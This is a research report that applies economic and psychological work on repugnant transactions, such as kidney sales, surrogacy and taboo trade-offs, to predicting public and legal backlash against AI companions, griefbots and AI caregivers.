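# Repugnant-market research as a predictor of public backlash against AI products

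## What a repugnant transaction is, and what would count as backlash

In economics, a repugnant transaction is an exchange that the participants want but third parties want to prevent on moral or religious grounds. Examples include selling a kidney and, in many countries, paying a surrogate mother. Alvin Roth, a Stanford economist who shared the 2012 Nobel memorial prize for work on market design, introduced the term in a 2007 essay and wrote a 2026 book about it, *Moral Economics*. Economists and legal scholars use the idea to explain why laws forbid some trades that both sides expect to gain from. Roth's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (February 2026) extends the idea to artificial intelligence, citing new survey evidence that Americans reject AI in a few jobs, including childcare, however well it performs. If that is right, research on older contested markets might help predict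 which AI products will meet public and legal resistance.

### Roth's definition

*Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) begins with the example of horsemeat. In 1998 Californians voted by 60 to 40 percent to outlaw its sale for human consumption. The majority wanted to stop other people from eating horse, including Californians from places where it is an ordinary dish. The measure had nothing to do with food safety. It still allowed horses to be slaughtered for other purposes, and apparently allowed the sale of pet food containing horsemeat.

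The 2026 book adds a condition. *Moral Economics reviewed in American Journal of Transplantation* (Roth, 2026) reproduces a review that quotes the new definition: all parties want the transaction, others think it should be forbidden for moral or religious reasons, and those others "can't detect that the transaction has taken place unless someone tells them". The last clause separates repugnance from ordinary complaints about harm to outsiders. The definition would cover a Sacramento voter's moral objection to what a diner in Los Angeles had for lunch, but not a neighbor's complaint about the smell of a tannery.

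Disgust is also different from repugnance. Roth told the interview site Thought Economics that nobody sells a drink made from another person's saliva because nobody would buy one, so no legislature has to forbid it. California needed a law against horsemeat only because some people wanted to eat it.

Repugnance also differs from concern for the safety of the people taking part. Roth's clearest example is dwarf tossing, a bar entertainment in which a large person pays to throw a small one. A safety regulator would require helmets and kneepads, but a bill Ontario considered in 2003 would have banned the activity altogether, and some French towns had already banned it. A Frenchman with dwarfism who earned his living this way fought the French bans up to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, arguing that there was no work for dwarves in France and that dignity consists in having a job. The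 committee ruled against him, accepting that France could ban the practice to protect public order, which it took to include human dignity.

That ruling blurs the line between repugnance and harm, since it treats an affront to dignity as an injury to everyone. *Repugnance and institutions* (Daou and Marciano, 2023) reports that the literature has no settled meaning for "repugnance" and that some scholars class it as a "moral externality" (an externality is a deal's negative effect on people outside it). Other critics of markets go further and argue that a repugnant trade corrupts a whole society's values, for instance that paid sex makes people value love less. This is a factual claim, and the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, in *Markets, repugnance, and externalities*, finds that its proponents have produced no evidence for it, although laws have varied enough between places and periods for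 the damage to show. For prediction, it matters whether an objector is pointing to damage that somebody could measure and reduce. Evidence and redesign can answer that kind of objection, but not one from somebody who would still want the trade stopped if the damage were gone.

### Kidney exchange and kidney sale

A healthy person can live with one kidney and donate the other. Often a patient has a willing donor, such as a wife or brother, whose kidney is incompatible. In a kidney exchange, which Roth helped to organise on a large scale, doctors match two such pairs so that each patient receives a kidney from the other patient's donor. In a kidney sale, the patient pays a stranger for a kidney. The surgery is the same in both cases, and its risk to a healthy donor is much the same.

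American law treats organ swaps and payment for organs differently. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 forbids anyone to transfer an organ for "valuable consideration". For years lawyers were unsure whether this covered swaps, until Congress amended the act in December 2007, with unanimous votes in both chambers, to make clear that it did not. Congress kept the ban on payment, even though thousands of Americans were dying each year on the waiting list. In 2006, a single issue of the *American Journal of Transplantation* carried both a paper by Roth and colleagues describing a new form of exchange and a proposal to give donors insurance, expenses and a fixed $5,000 for pain and suffering. Nobody objected to the exchange, but an editorial condemned the proposal's "moral cost".

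So payment alone can change whether people accept a transaction, though not everywhere. Iran permits payment to living kidney donors. Germany confines living donation to families to prevent payment, a rule that also blocks most kidney exchanges. When surgeons carried out Europe's first exchange in 1999, German news media denounced one of them as an organ trafficker. It also matters who pays. *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2016) found that the median respondent would support payments by a public agency if they raised the annual supply of kidneys by six percentage points, but would want a thirty-point rise before supporting private deals. The paper attributes the difference to worries about fairness. Some repugnant transactions involve no payment. Roth gives same-sex marriage as an example in *A Nobel Economist Explains Why Some Markets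 Make Us Uneasy*.

### Four AI products

An AI companion is a chatbot or device designed for a continuing emotional relationship with its user. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) names Replika, Nomi.ai and Character.ai as popular services, with millions of users between them. Synthetic intimacy is romantic or sexual interaction with a chatbot, avatar or robot, and companion apps often offer it. A griefbot imitates a particular dead person, usually for the bereaved, and may draw on messages and recordings the person left behind. An AI caregiver looks after children, the old or the sick.

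All four fit one part of Roth's definition very well, because a conversation on a phone is very hard for outsiders to detect. They fit other parts less well, starting with who the parties are. Marigold and Logel (2026), in *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling*, recount how the psychologist Denise Marigold took out a paid Replika subscription, chose an avatar of an attractive middle-aged man and named him Nate. The willing parties were Marigold and the company behind Replika, and Nate was the product. Much of the argument about kidneys and surrogacy concerns the person who sells, and whether poverty pushed that person into it. Here there is no such person, so worry about exploitation has to focus on the customer, as it does when Muldoon and Parke accuse companion apps of exploiting loneliness.

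It is also less clear what an AI companion company sells than what a kidney seller does. The company sells access to software, and nobody gives up affection the way a kidney seller gives up a kidney. Muldoon and Parke still describe the business as commodifying intimacy. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, objects more narrowly to hidden advertising, because a companion that slips paid promotion into an affectionate exchange erases the line between a market transaction and an intimate one. Figueroa would prohibit hidden promotion and keep commercial and non-commercial conversation apart, which would not satisfy someone who finds the whole relationship repugnant.

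Griefbots and AI caregivers also fit the definition poorly because it requires all parties to be willing. The dead person whom a griefbot imitates may never have agreed to it. A parent, a daughter or a nursing home chooses the AI caregiver for a toddler or a patient with dementia. People may oppose these products because consent is missing, which is a different objection from repugnance, and a consent rule could address it.

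### Four kinds of backlash

"Backlash" can mean anything from a negative answer in a poll to a prison sentence, so it is better to count four outcomes separately: disapproval in surveys, stigma or refusal to use the product, withdrawal of the product by the company, and legal restrictions or penalties.

One often occurs without the others. Roth and colleagues surveyed people in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States about prostitution, surrogacy and kidney exchange between rich and poorer countries. Large majorities in all four favoured legalising surrogacy and the kidney exchanges, although the countries' laws differ greatly. Roth says Americans mildly favour more generosity to kidney donors, but that the minority who oppose payment feel far more strongly, and that a candidate who campaigned for it would lose more votes than they gained. A poll that records only how many people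 disapprove will miss this difference in strength of feeling.

Stigma can hurt a business that is entirely legal. Daou and Marciano describe research by Erwin Dekker and Julien Gradoz on MindGeek, the parent company of the pornography site Pornhub, which had to devise special strategies to limit the damage from its reputation. An outcry can also lead a company or a government to withdraw a project without any law requiring it. In July 2003, senators denounced a government-funded market in which traders would have bet on terrorist attacks, and one called it a trade in death. Its sponsors scrapped the plan amid the publicity.

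This report further divides laws into bans on adult use and protective rules. A ban on adult use stops consenting adults from using or buying a product. A protective rule leaves adult use legal but requires disclosure, age limits, crisis procedures or consent. Headlines tend to call both "bans". For example, the Associated Press headline *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) refers to a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. The law prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion features for users under 18, and it lets the state attorney general seek damages or the shutdown of an offending chatbot. Providers must also check ages by more than one method, at least one of which does not depend on government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Adults in New York may still use AI companions as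 before, so the law is a protective rule. So are most of the provisions that *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) places under transparency, such as a duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI system.

Tennessee's Senate Bill 1493, as Senator Becky Massey introduced it in December 2025, falls on the other side of the line. It would have made knowingly training an AI to "provide emotional support" through open-ended conversation, or to act as a companion, a Class A felony, according to PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*. The bill was aimed at developers, but it would also have prevented adults from having newly trained companions. The closest enacted laws are those of Illinois and Nevada, which in 2025 barred AI from practising therapy, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*.

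### What each explanation predicts

Roth wrote in his 2007 essay that predicting when repugnance will be decisive "is difficult" because people judge apparently similar activities in opposite ways. Dwarf tossing is illegal in many places, while wife carrying, a race in which large men carry small women over an obstacle course, has a world championship. These judgments also change over time, as they did with lending at interest. Any attempt to predict backlash against AI products from this research therefore has to do better than a list of things that sound distasteful, and better than three other explanations.

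| Explanation | What opponents object to | Expected backlash | If the product improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repugnance | The transaction itself | Bans on adult use | Opposition remains |
| Harm to users | Injury, dependence or deception | Protective rules, mostly for children | Opposition falls if the product becomes safer |
| Poor performance | Errors, unreliability or cost | Reluctance to use it, with little lasting law | Opposition fades |
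| Organised interests | Lost income or status | Laws that follow lobbying more than opinion | Opposition may grow, since the competitor is stronger |

The last column offers the best way to tell them apart, and researchers have begun to use it. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked Americans to rate occupations twice, first with AI as it is and then with AI that outperforms people at lower cost. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* explains that objections based on performance should disappear at the second rating, leaving those based on principle.

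The test is less decisive for companions than for filing clerks. A more capable companion is more charming and more constantly available, and so may be harder to leave. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the absence of any natural end to the relationship among its potentially harmful traits, and better conversation does not change that. Someone who still opposes a more capable companion may therefore be worried about dependence and have no objection in principle. A better test is whether opposition would survive proof that the product was safe and did its users good. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* asked people who opposed various uses of AI a version of this question, and most said their view would not change. What people say about a hypothetical is weaker evidence than what they do when the benefits arrive.

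The influence of organised interests is harder to isolate, because they can make the same arguments as everyone else. Roth suggests that insurers may have done this in the dispute over viatical settlements, in which investors buy the life insurance policies of dying people. The insurers had money at stake, but their opposition also appealed to distaste for profiting from an early death. Moral language at a legislative hearing is therefore poor evidence of repugnance. A law that passes where the public is indifferent and a profession is well organised would be better evidence of that profession's influence.

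The therapy laws of Illinois and Nevada restrict what adults may be offered, as repugnance would predict, but they also address fears of patient harm and protect the work of licensed therapists. These explanations lead to different predictions. If the laws are a response to fears of harm, good trial results for therapy chatbots should lead to looser restrictions. If therapists' lobbying produced the laws, the same results could make their defenders fight harder.

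## Features that make people want a transaction stopped

People object to the sale of kidneys, votes and horsemeat, which have little obviously in common. Predicting whether they will object to a new product requires some explanation of why they object to these sales. Some researchers ask people to rate many contested transactions and look for patterns in the ratings. Others change one detail of a transaction, such as the price or the seller's income, and measure how many more people then want it stopped.

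### Five dimensions of repugnance

*What makes a market transaction morally repugnant?* (Leuker, Samartzidis and Hertwig, 2021) reports the broadest set of ratings. In two online surveys in the United Kingdom, 1,554 respondents rated how repugnant they found 51 transactions, ranging from alcohol and life insurance to surrogacy, votes and dwarf tossing. They also scored the transactions on 21 other characteristics, such as whether a trade caused disgust, affected the seller's dignity or left people open to exploitation.

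Many of these ratings overlap, since a trade that disgusts people usually angers them too. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for ratings that rise and fall together. It treats each rating as a weighted sum of a few underlying scores plus a remainder, and finds a small set of scores that reproduces most of the pattern. Here the 21 characteristics reduced to five dimensions:

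- Moral outrage: anger and disgust at the transaction, little empathy for the people taking part, and a belief that it harms society.
- Need for regulation: how far people want the transaction regulated.
- Incommensurability: how far the worth of the thing resists translation into money.
- Exploitation: how far the transaction may take advantage of disadvantaged people.
- Unknown risk: how far sellers face risks that they do not know about or cannot fully anticipate.

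The two samples largely agreed on which transactions were repugnant. Selling the right to hunt endangered animals, selling brides and selling votes drew the strongest disapproval.

Moral outrage and the need for regulation are of limited use for forecasting. Anger, disgust and a wish for rules are nearly the same thing as repugnance, so finding them alongside it explains little. Outrage predicts how strongly people want a trade regulated, but not whether it is legal. British respondents, for example, found carbon emissions trading highly repugnant, yet it is lawful in the UK. Incommensurability, exploitation and unknown risk are more useful because a company can assess them before launch.

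These features also point to different remedies. In *What makes a market transaction morally repugnant?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, Ralph Hertwig argues that two transactions can be equally repugnant for very different reasons. Policy can protect vulnerable people if the main worry is exploitation, or reduce the risks and explain them clearly if the main worry is unknown risk. Both remedies can take the form of protective rules, but neither would satisfy someone who thinks the thing should have no price at all and therefore has more reason to want a ban.

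Two of the 51 transactions are fairly close to AI products. When respondents rated how taboo each transaction was, an escort service offering paid dates without sex ranked 33rd, and a company's sale of an algorithm that predicts patients' life expectancy to a hospital ranked 35th. Both ranked below selling a living person's kidney (17th) and surrogacy (25th), and just above gambling (37th). Paid company therefore seems to be only moderately taboo, at least when a human provides it.

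Reactions also depend on who is judging. In *Who finds what repugnant and why?*, Leuker, Samartzidis and Hertwig report that respondents found the whole set of transactions more repugnant if they held some goods sacred, thought religion important, reasoned from moral rules or had conservative politics. Respondents who valued market efficiency found the set less repugnant. People in different places could therefore react quite differently to the same product.

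Ratings like these show which features go together. They cannot show that removing a feature would change anybody's mind, which takes an experiment.

### Inequality and price

A payment can look coercive if it is large, because a poor person may feel unable to turn it down, or exploitative if it is small, because the seller gets so little in return. Critics of kidney sales make both complaints. *Inequality as a Constraint on (Repugnant) Markets* (Hild and Schmidhäuser, 2026) tested whether these objections depend on how rich the buyer is compared with the seller.

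In late 2025 the researchers recruited 1,073 people online, half in the United States and half in nine European countries. Each participant read descriptions of five contested trades and, for comparison, the sale of a coin collection, and said whether society should prevent each one. Only the incomes differed between the three groups. In the first, the buyer and seller each earned about $101,000 a year. In the second, each earned about $33,000. In the third, the buyer earned $101,000 and the seller $33,000. The table gives the percentage of each group that wanted society to step in.

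| Transaction | Both well off | Both on low incomes | Richer buyer, poorer seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid surrogacy | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Prostitution | 27 | 34 | 38 |
| Kidney sale | 35 | 37 | 45 |
| Loan sharking | 46 | 53 | 54 |
| Waste trade between countries | 48 | 47 | 51 |
| Coin collection | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Averaged over the five contested trades, opposition was about 7 percentage points higher with unequal parties than with two well-off ones, an increase of a fifth. The increases for surrogacy and waste were too small to be statistically significant on their own. The seller's low income accounts for part of the overall rise, but opposition was still 4 points higher when a poor seller faced a richer buyer than when both were poor, a difference that only just reached significance (p ≈ 0.046). In another question, about as many people wanted to stop a kidney sale when the buyer earned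 $1 million and the seller $100,000 as when the seller was poor, which suggests that an income gap can cause opposition even when nobody is in need.

The experimenters then set the kidney's price at either $15,000 or $150,000. When the buyer was richer than the seller, the lower price raised opposition by 10.5 points. When their incomes were equal, the price made little difference. The abstract reports that high prices increased opposition in that case, but the results show a weak effect at best. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a low price can look exploitative, but the claim that a high price looks coercive still depends mainly on earlier studies, which Hild and Schmidhäuser cite.

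Participants also rated the kidney sale on six moral concerns. Inequality raised the exploitation rating by about a tenth of the scale, whereas poverty on both sides did not raise it. Of the six concerns, the belief that allowing such sales would harm society in the long run best separated people who wanted the sale stopped from people who did not. The two groups differed on it by almost half the scale. In the ratings that Leuker and colleagues collected, a belief in harm to society also went together with anger and disgust. It is therefore hard to separate repugnance from fear of harm by asking people for their reasons, since expecting harm may be either a cause or a result of their opposition to a trade.

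### Paying kidney donors

Another approach is to tell people what the consequences will be and see whether they change their minds. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) did this in *Paying for Kidneys?* with a sample of 2,666 Americans that matched the adult population in sex, age, race and education.

Each respondent read about one of eight schemes for paying kidney donors, chosen at random. The schemes paid $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in benefits such as tax credits and tuition vouchers. In half of them, the patient who received the kidney paid for it. In the others, a public agency paid, and kidneys went to patients based on medical urgency, waiting time and similar criteria. Respondents then chose five times between their scheme and the existing unpaid system. For each choice, they had to assume that the scheme would produce a given number of transplants a year. That number rose with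 each choice, from 19,000, which was roughly the existing number and half of what patients needed, to 38,000, which was enough for everyone.

The economists describe these choices with the formula U = Π + ρQ. U is the benefit a voter sees in the scheme compared with the current system, Π is the voter's reaction to the scheme itself, whatever it achieves, Q is the number of extra transplants, and ρ is the value the voter puts on each one. The voter supports the scheme if U is positive. Somebody who dislikes the scheme (Π is negative) but values transplants (ρ is positive) will support it once Q exceeds −Π/ρ, the number of extra transplants that offsets the dislike.

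Average support for payment rose from 57 percent with no extra transplants to about 70 percent if the shortage ended. Who paid mattered slightly more than ending the shortage. Support rose from 64 to 77 percent when a public agency paid, and from 49 to 63 percent when patients paid. A patient-funded scheme that ended the shortage was therefore about as popular as a publicly funded one that produced no extra transplants. The amount paid made no significant difference, nor did the choice between cash and other benefits.

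The fairness concern behind this gap was mainly about other patients, not donors. *The Morality of Market Exchanges* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2026) therefore stresses institutions that separate compensating the donor from deciding who gets the organ. *Economists, Kidneys, and the Politics of Payment* (Krawiec, 2026) describes a Chicago Booth survey in which economists made similar distinctions. They supported kidney exchange most strongly, still broadly supported public benefits for donors, and were more divided over payment by hospitals.

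Two thirds of respondents in the experiment never changed their answer, which is not visible in the averages. Of all respondents, 46 percent supported their scheme at every level of transplants and 21 percent opposed it at every level. Another 18 percent switched from opposition to support as the number of transplants rose, almost 40 percent of them at the first increase. A further 4.5 percent switched from support to opposition, and the remaining 11 percent answered in no clear pattern.

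Many of the 21 percent who rejected their scheme outright would probably have accepted another version, so the figure doesn't measure how many people reject all payment. Each respondent saw a randomly assigned scheme, and the share who always opposed it ranged from 10 percent, when a public agency gave $30,000 in non-cash benefits, to 30 percent, when patients gave $100,000 in non-cash benefits. In terms of the formula, some opponents may hold a protected value, which they would not trade for any number of lives, but others may have a threshold above 38,000 transplants.

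But the firm opponents also acted on their views. The researchers offered respondents an extra dollar if they would let the team give a dollar to a foundation that favours expanding compensation for donors. Among people who had opposed their scheme at every level, 21 percent agreed, compared with 43 percent of everyone else. Refusal had other causes too, because most people who were not firm opponents also turned the money down. The firm opponents were also about 50 percent more likely to leave a written comment at the end. If they are equally vocal outside surveys, a fifth of the public could look like a much larger group.

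### Who gains, and who can refuse

Critics of markets in kidneys, surrogacy and sex usually argue that the buyer gains at the seller's expense. Jauernig and Brea Martínez-Collado (2026), in *Losers and winners*, checked whether the public agrees. They asked 105 Americans whether the buyer and the seller each ended up better or worse off in 14 transactions. Respondents failed to see a benefit for both sides in 66 percent of contested trades and 61 percent of ordinary ones, such as buying a shirt, and the difference was not statistically significant. When they thought one side had won at the other's expense, they more often named the seller as the winner, even for surrogacy and sex work, except in the cases of kidneys and warehouse labour.

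Respondents thought sellers of contested goods lost out about 20 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for ordinary sellers. The sample is small, and the results for individual goods may not hold in a larger one. Still, if people doubt that a shirt sale benefits both sides but nobody wants to ban shirts, the belief that somebody loses cannot fully explain repugnance.

The result is awkward for companies that sell AI companions. In a kidney sale, sympathy for a poor seller conflicts with the assumption that whoever gets the money has won. With a companion subscription, the company gets the money and the lonely customer gets the sympathy, so the assumption and the sympathy both count against the company. However, participants in these experiments did not judge such a case.

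Whether the weaker party can refuse also matters. Erkut and Kübler (2026) studied this in a laboratory experiment, which they summarize for general readers in *Repugnant Transactions*. One person could pay another to sit through ten minutes of either a painful tone or simple waiting in their place. In some versions the second person could turn down the offer, and in others they could not. Uninvolved spectators, who had heard a minute of the tone themselves, decided in advance whether to allow the deal. Most rejected it only when the consequences were severe and the second person could not refuse. A survey in Germany found the same pattern for kidney sales, while respondents on average found commercial surrogacy acceptable.

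An earlier abstract of the work, *Repugnant Transactions*, lists several ways people can lose the power to decide. They may be unable to reject an offer, they may give in to social pressure, or someone who profits from the deal may decide for them. The last could describe a nursing home that saves money by giving a patient an AI caregiver. An adult who downloads a companion app has much more power to decide, at least at first.

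In *Double standards*, Erkut and Kübler (2026) tested the common complaint that bans let spectators overrule the people whose lives are at issue. They asked both parties to the laboratory deal for their own verdicts. Spectators judged the deal much as the weaker party did. The person with the power to make offers was more accepting, whether the consequences were mild or severe. A real right to refuse lowered opposition in every group and removed most of the disagreement between them.

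This suggests that people who design and sell AI products may be poor judges of how others will react. It is weaker evidence about users, because the experimenters assigned participants their roles, whereas users of AI companions choose the product and may well like it more than spectators or non-users do.

People also overestimate how much others object to a transaction. Respondents in Germany thought others would condemn kidney sales and surrogacy more than they did themselves. Hild and Schmidhäuser's participants could earn a bonus for accurate guesses, yet on average they expected 44 percent of the others to favour preventing a trade, when only 33 percent did. A company or legislator who relies on a general sense of what the public will tolerate may therefore overestimate the opposition.

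### A companion subscription, dimension by dimension

Suppose a company sells an AI companion for $20 a month to a lonely man of sixty. He talks to it every evening, and it tells him it has missed him. Leuker and colleagues' dimensions describe what a third party might object to here, and a designer could address only some of these objections.

Unknown risk is the easiest of these features to reduce. Here the customer bears the risk. He does not know whether a year of evenings with the companion will leave him less lonely or cut him off from other people, or whether the company will change its personality or shut it down. The company could run trials, publish the results, warn him about signs of dependence and promise notice of any major change. But it could not tell him the effects of ten years of use until someone had used the product that long.

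The designer can partly control exploitation. Because the weaker party is now the one who pays, the price effect that Hild and Schmidhäuser found would presumably reverse, with a high price looking exploitative and a low one harmless. The company could keep the fee low and flat, never offer an upgrade in the middle of an emotional conversation, and make cancelling easy. If the laboratory results on the right to refuse apply here, easy cancelling might do more than a discount, although a man who has grown attached may find it hard to leave even when it takes one click. The company would still earn money from his loneliness and be far richer than he is.

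Having a public health service pay the $20 would probably make less difference than public payment did for kidneys. Americans much preferred public payment for kidneys to payment by patients, chiefly because kidneys are scarce and they thought payment by patients was unfair to other patients. One man's subscription does not deprive anybody else of a companion.

The need for regulation depends partly on how well the company deals with these first two problems. It could introduce crisis procedures and age checks before any law required them. But whether people trust it to police itself may depend more on the technology industry's reputation than on anything in the app.

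Moral outrage at AI companions combines a belief that they harm society with disgust at the idea of affection for a machine, or contempt for the man who feels it. Evidence could change the belief, for instance if subscribers turned out to see their friends more often. The disgust or contempt would be much harder to shift. Removing romantic features might help, but some customers want the product for those features.

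Incommensurability is the dimension the designer can do least about. The company can describe the fee as a software subscription, like one for music, but the companion tells the man every evening that it cares about him, and it will stop if his payment fails. Somebody who thinks affection should not have a price will object whether the fee is $20 or $2, and however many safety trials the product passes.

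## Taboo trade-offs: when benefits do not change minds

Psychologists use the term "taboo trade-off" for a choice that weighs something held sacred, such as a life or a friendship, against money or convenience. Such choices offend people who think affection should have no price. These people would probably say the same of a vote or a child, and would not change their minds on hearing that the price was fair. If a product asks people to make a taboo trade-off, its benefits may do little to win over opponents, and promoting those benefits may even strengthen their opposition.

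### Rules for families, ranks, equals and markets

The main theory of why some trade-offs are taboo comes from the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, argue that people everywhere organise their dealings with one another by four sets of rules:

- Communal sharing: members of a group give and take without keeping count, as in a close family.
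- Authority ranking: some people stand above others, as in an army.
- Equality matching: turns and favours balance out, as in a car pool.
- Market pricing: people exchange things in proportion to their value, as in a shop.

Each set permits a different kind of arithmetic. Communal sharing only separates those who belong from those who don't. Authority ranking puts people in order without saying how far apart they are. Equality matching lets people add and subtract, so a car pool member who has driven three times when everyone else has driven five owes two turns. Only market pricing uses ratios, so it is the only one in which it makes sense to ask how much of one thing is worth a given amount of another. Fiske and Tetlock imagine a newcomer to the car pool who owns a Mercedes and offers to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth, since her car is more comfortable. The other members could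 work out whether this is a good deal, just as they do when they buy a car, but they would still be annoyed because she is applying market pricing to an arrangement among equals.

The same act can fall under any of the four. Paying for a meal is required at a restaurant, but offering to pay one's mother for Thanksgiving dinner insults her.

Fiske and Tetlock predict that the strength of the reaction depends on which rules replace which. They suggest that people in most cultures value communal sharing most, then authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing. Replacing rules with ones lower in this order causes offence, and a bigger drop causes more. Market pricing in a communal relationship, such as an offer to buy somebody's kidney, causes the most. A move up the order is usually harmless, so a restaurant owner who refuses a customer's money just seems kind.

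On this theory, the comparison itself causes the offence. A father who works out what his daughter is worth in dollars has failed as a father in other people's eyes, however high the figure. In Fiske and Tetlock's words, "to compare is to destroy". This goes further than the difficulty of pricing things that Leuker and colleagues measured, since people can find it difficult to compare two houses without being ashamed of trying.

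In 1997 the theory rested mainly on examples and pilot data. It also has a weakness as a forecasting tool, because its predictions depend on which rules people apply, and cultures differ over this. Among the Moose of Burkina Faso, neighbours would help to build a house for nothing and take offence at an offer of wages. The Moose also told a story that French parents kept accounts and handed their grown children an itemised bill. A new product may have no settled rule, and Fiske and Tetlock expect people to argue by analogy with something familiar. An AI companion could seem like a friend or like an interactive novel. The theory predicts outrage at the monthly fee only if people settle on the comparison with a friend, and it cannot predict whether they will.

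### The hospital administrator

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) tested part of the theory in experiments. It distinguished taboo trade-offs from routine and tragic ones. A routine trade-off exchanges money for an ordinary good, such as a house. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, such as one child's life against another's.

The first experiment involved 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged five routine purchases, including food and a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, organs, adoption rights and a substitute to serve one's jail sentence. The researchers combined anger, harsh judgments of anyone who would allow the deal, and a wish to punish such people into one outrage score. This score averaged 4.48 out of 7 for the taboo purchases and 2.68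 for the routine ones. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all reacted strongly to the taboo list. The libertarians barely reacted, but there were only 12 of them. In their written comments, they instead directed their anger at people they saw as busybodies who invent injuries to third parties.

In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a manager at a large hospital who must decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In the taboo version, saving Johnny will cost the hospital $1 million that it could spend on better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In the tragic version, there is only one liver, and a six-year-old needs it just as badly. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it very difficult and took a long time. The table shows the average outrage at Robert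 on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Robert's choice | What he does | Decides quickly | Decides slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or $1 million (taboo) | Saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or $1 million (taboo) | Keeps the money | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or another boy (tragic) | Saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Johnny or another boy (tragic) | Saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Participants were most outraged when Robert kept the money, however long he took to decide. When he saved Johnny, outrage was almost two points higher if he thought for a long time than if he decided at once, even though the boy lived in both cases. When he had to choose between two boys, participants judged him more favourably if he thought for a long time. They most wanted to see him dismissed, punished or dropped as a friend when he thought for a long time and then kept the money.

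If a company trying to be responsible publishes a careful analysis weighing children's safety against the cost of protecting them, readers may condemn it for making the comparison at all, even if it then chose the safest design.

Participants who had read the taboo version were also more willing than the others to volunteer for an organ donation campaign (4.88 against 4.06 out of 7), and most willing when Robert had hesitated. In the first experiment, liberals and conservatives were about a point more willing to campaign against legalising the sale of adoption rights if they had judged the list of taboo deals first. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing. They theorise that merely thinking about a taboo trade-off makes people feel tainted, and that people respond by reaffirming the threatened value. They concede that there is a simpler explanation, that reading about a dying boy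 persuades people that hospitals need more livers. Either way, publicity for a taboo deal may lead people to volunteer against it, although the researchers measured only what people said they would do.

Sacred values can also limit what information people think it is right to use. In a third experiment, 199 students judged an insurance executive deciding where to sell home insurance. Students with liberal views on race objected most to higher premiums in high-risk towns when they learned that those towns were mostly Black. They thought the company should not use the risk figures even if they were true, though they were no more likely than other students to dispute them. This objection is principle-based, since better data would not answer it.

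### Making a taboo choice look tragic

In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a violation of a sacred value once somebody redescribes it as a routine or tragic trade-off. This would be easy to do in the hospital example, because Robert's million dollars would buy equipment that saves patients. If he describes the decision as one between Johnny and several other children whom a new intensive care unit would save, the choice becomes tragic, although the budget has not changed. People who would have condemned him for hesitating now have a reason to respect him for it.

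Fiske and Tetlock describe other ways officials escape blame for such decisions, including vague language, delay and passing the decision to somebody else. They think an honest account of the trade-off is probably the least effective approach, at least politically.

The same thing may happen in war. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, draws on this psychology to argue that a taboo against a weapon can stop constraining a decision-maker when it conflicts with another norm. For example, a general who believes that a forbidden weapon would save his soldiers' lives has to choose between the taboo and his duty to protect them.

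A nursing home describes a taboo trade-off if it says it bought an AI caregiver to cut its wage bill, but something closer to a tragic one if it says its nurses could not otherwise reach every patient at night. Forecasts based only on a product's features will miss this difference. Describing the trade-off differently works only if people believe that the benefit also serves a sacred value, and it does not persuade everyone. The firm opponents in the kidney experiment rejected their scheme even though the benefit was more transplants.

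### Protected values and the test for them

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca named this kind of refusal in *Protected Values* (1997). A protected value is one that its holder says must not be traded for any amount of another good.

Baron and Spranca argued that protected values come from rules about what a person may do, not from judgments about results. If so, people who refuse to trade away such a value should also regard a small violation as about as bad as a large one, feel a personal duty not to take part, and get angry at the suggestion of a trade. They may also deny that any trade is necessary, for instance by insisting that there must be some other way to get the benefit. Baron and Spranca found that these responses did tend to go together.

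Researchers usually test for protected values with two survey questions. They first ask whether respondents oppose a practice, then ask those who do whether it should be prohibited no matter how great its benefits and how small its risks. They treat a yes to the second question as evidence of consequence insensitivity, meaning that the respondent would still oppose the practice even if it were shown to be safe and beneficial.

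Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin applied this test to a technology in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016). In their American sample, 64 percent opposed genetically modified food. Of the opponents, 71 percent (about 45 percent of the whole sample) said it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. These absolute opponents were more disgusted than other respondents by the thought of eating such food. Scott and colleagues concluded that arguments about risks and benefits would not persuade many of them.

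The finding set a precedent for studying other technologies, including AI. It also shows the risk of predicting laws from surveys. Close to half the sample had said they wanted a ban, but genetically modified food remained legal and common in American shops. In 2016 Congress passed a protective rule that required manufacturers to disclose it.

Critics doubt that so many people are really indifferent to consequences. In *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2020), Edward Royzman and colleagues argued that many apparently absolute opponents do respond to risk or benefit when researchers ask differently. One problem is that the standard question requires people to imagine something they may not believe. Someone convinced that modified food causes cancer may say "no matter how small the risks" without picturing a world in which the risks are small. Others may choose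 the strongest statement on offer to show how strongly they feel.

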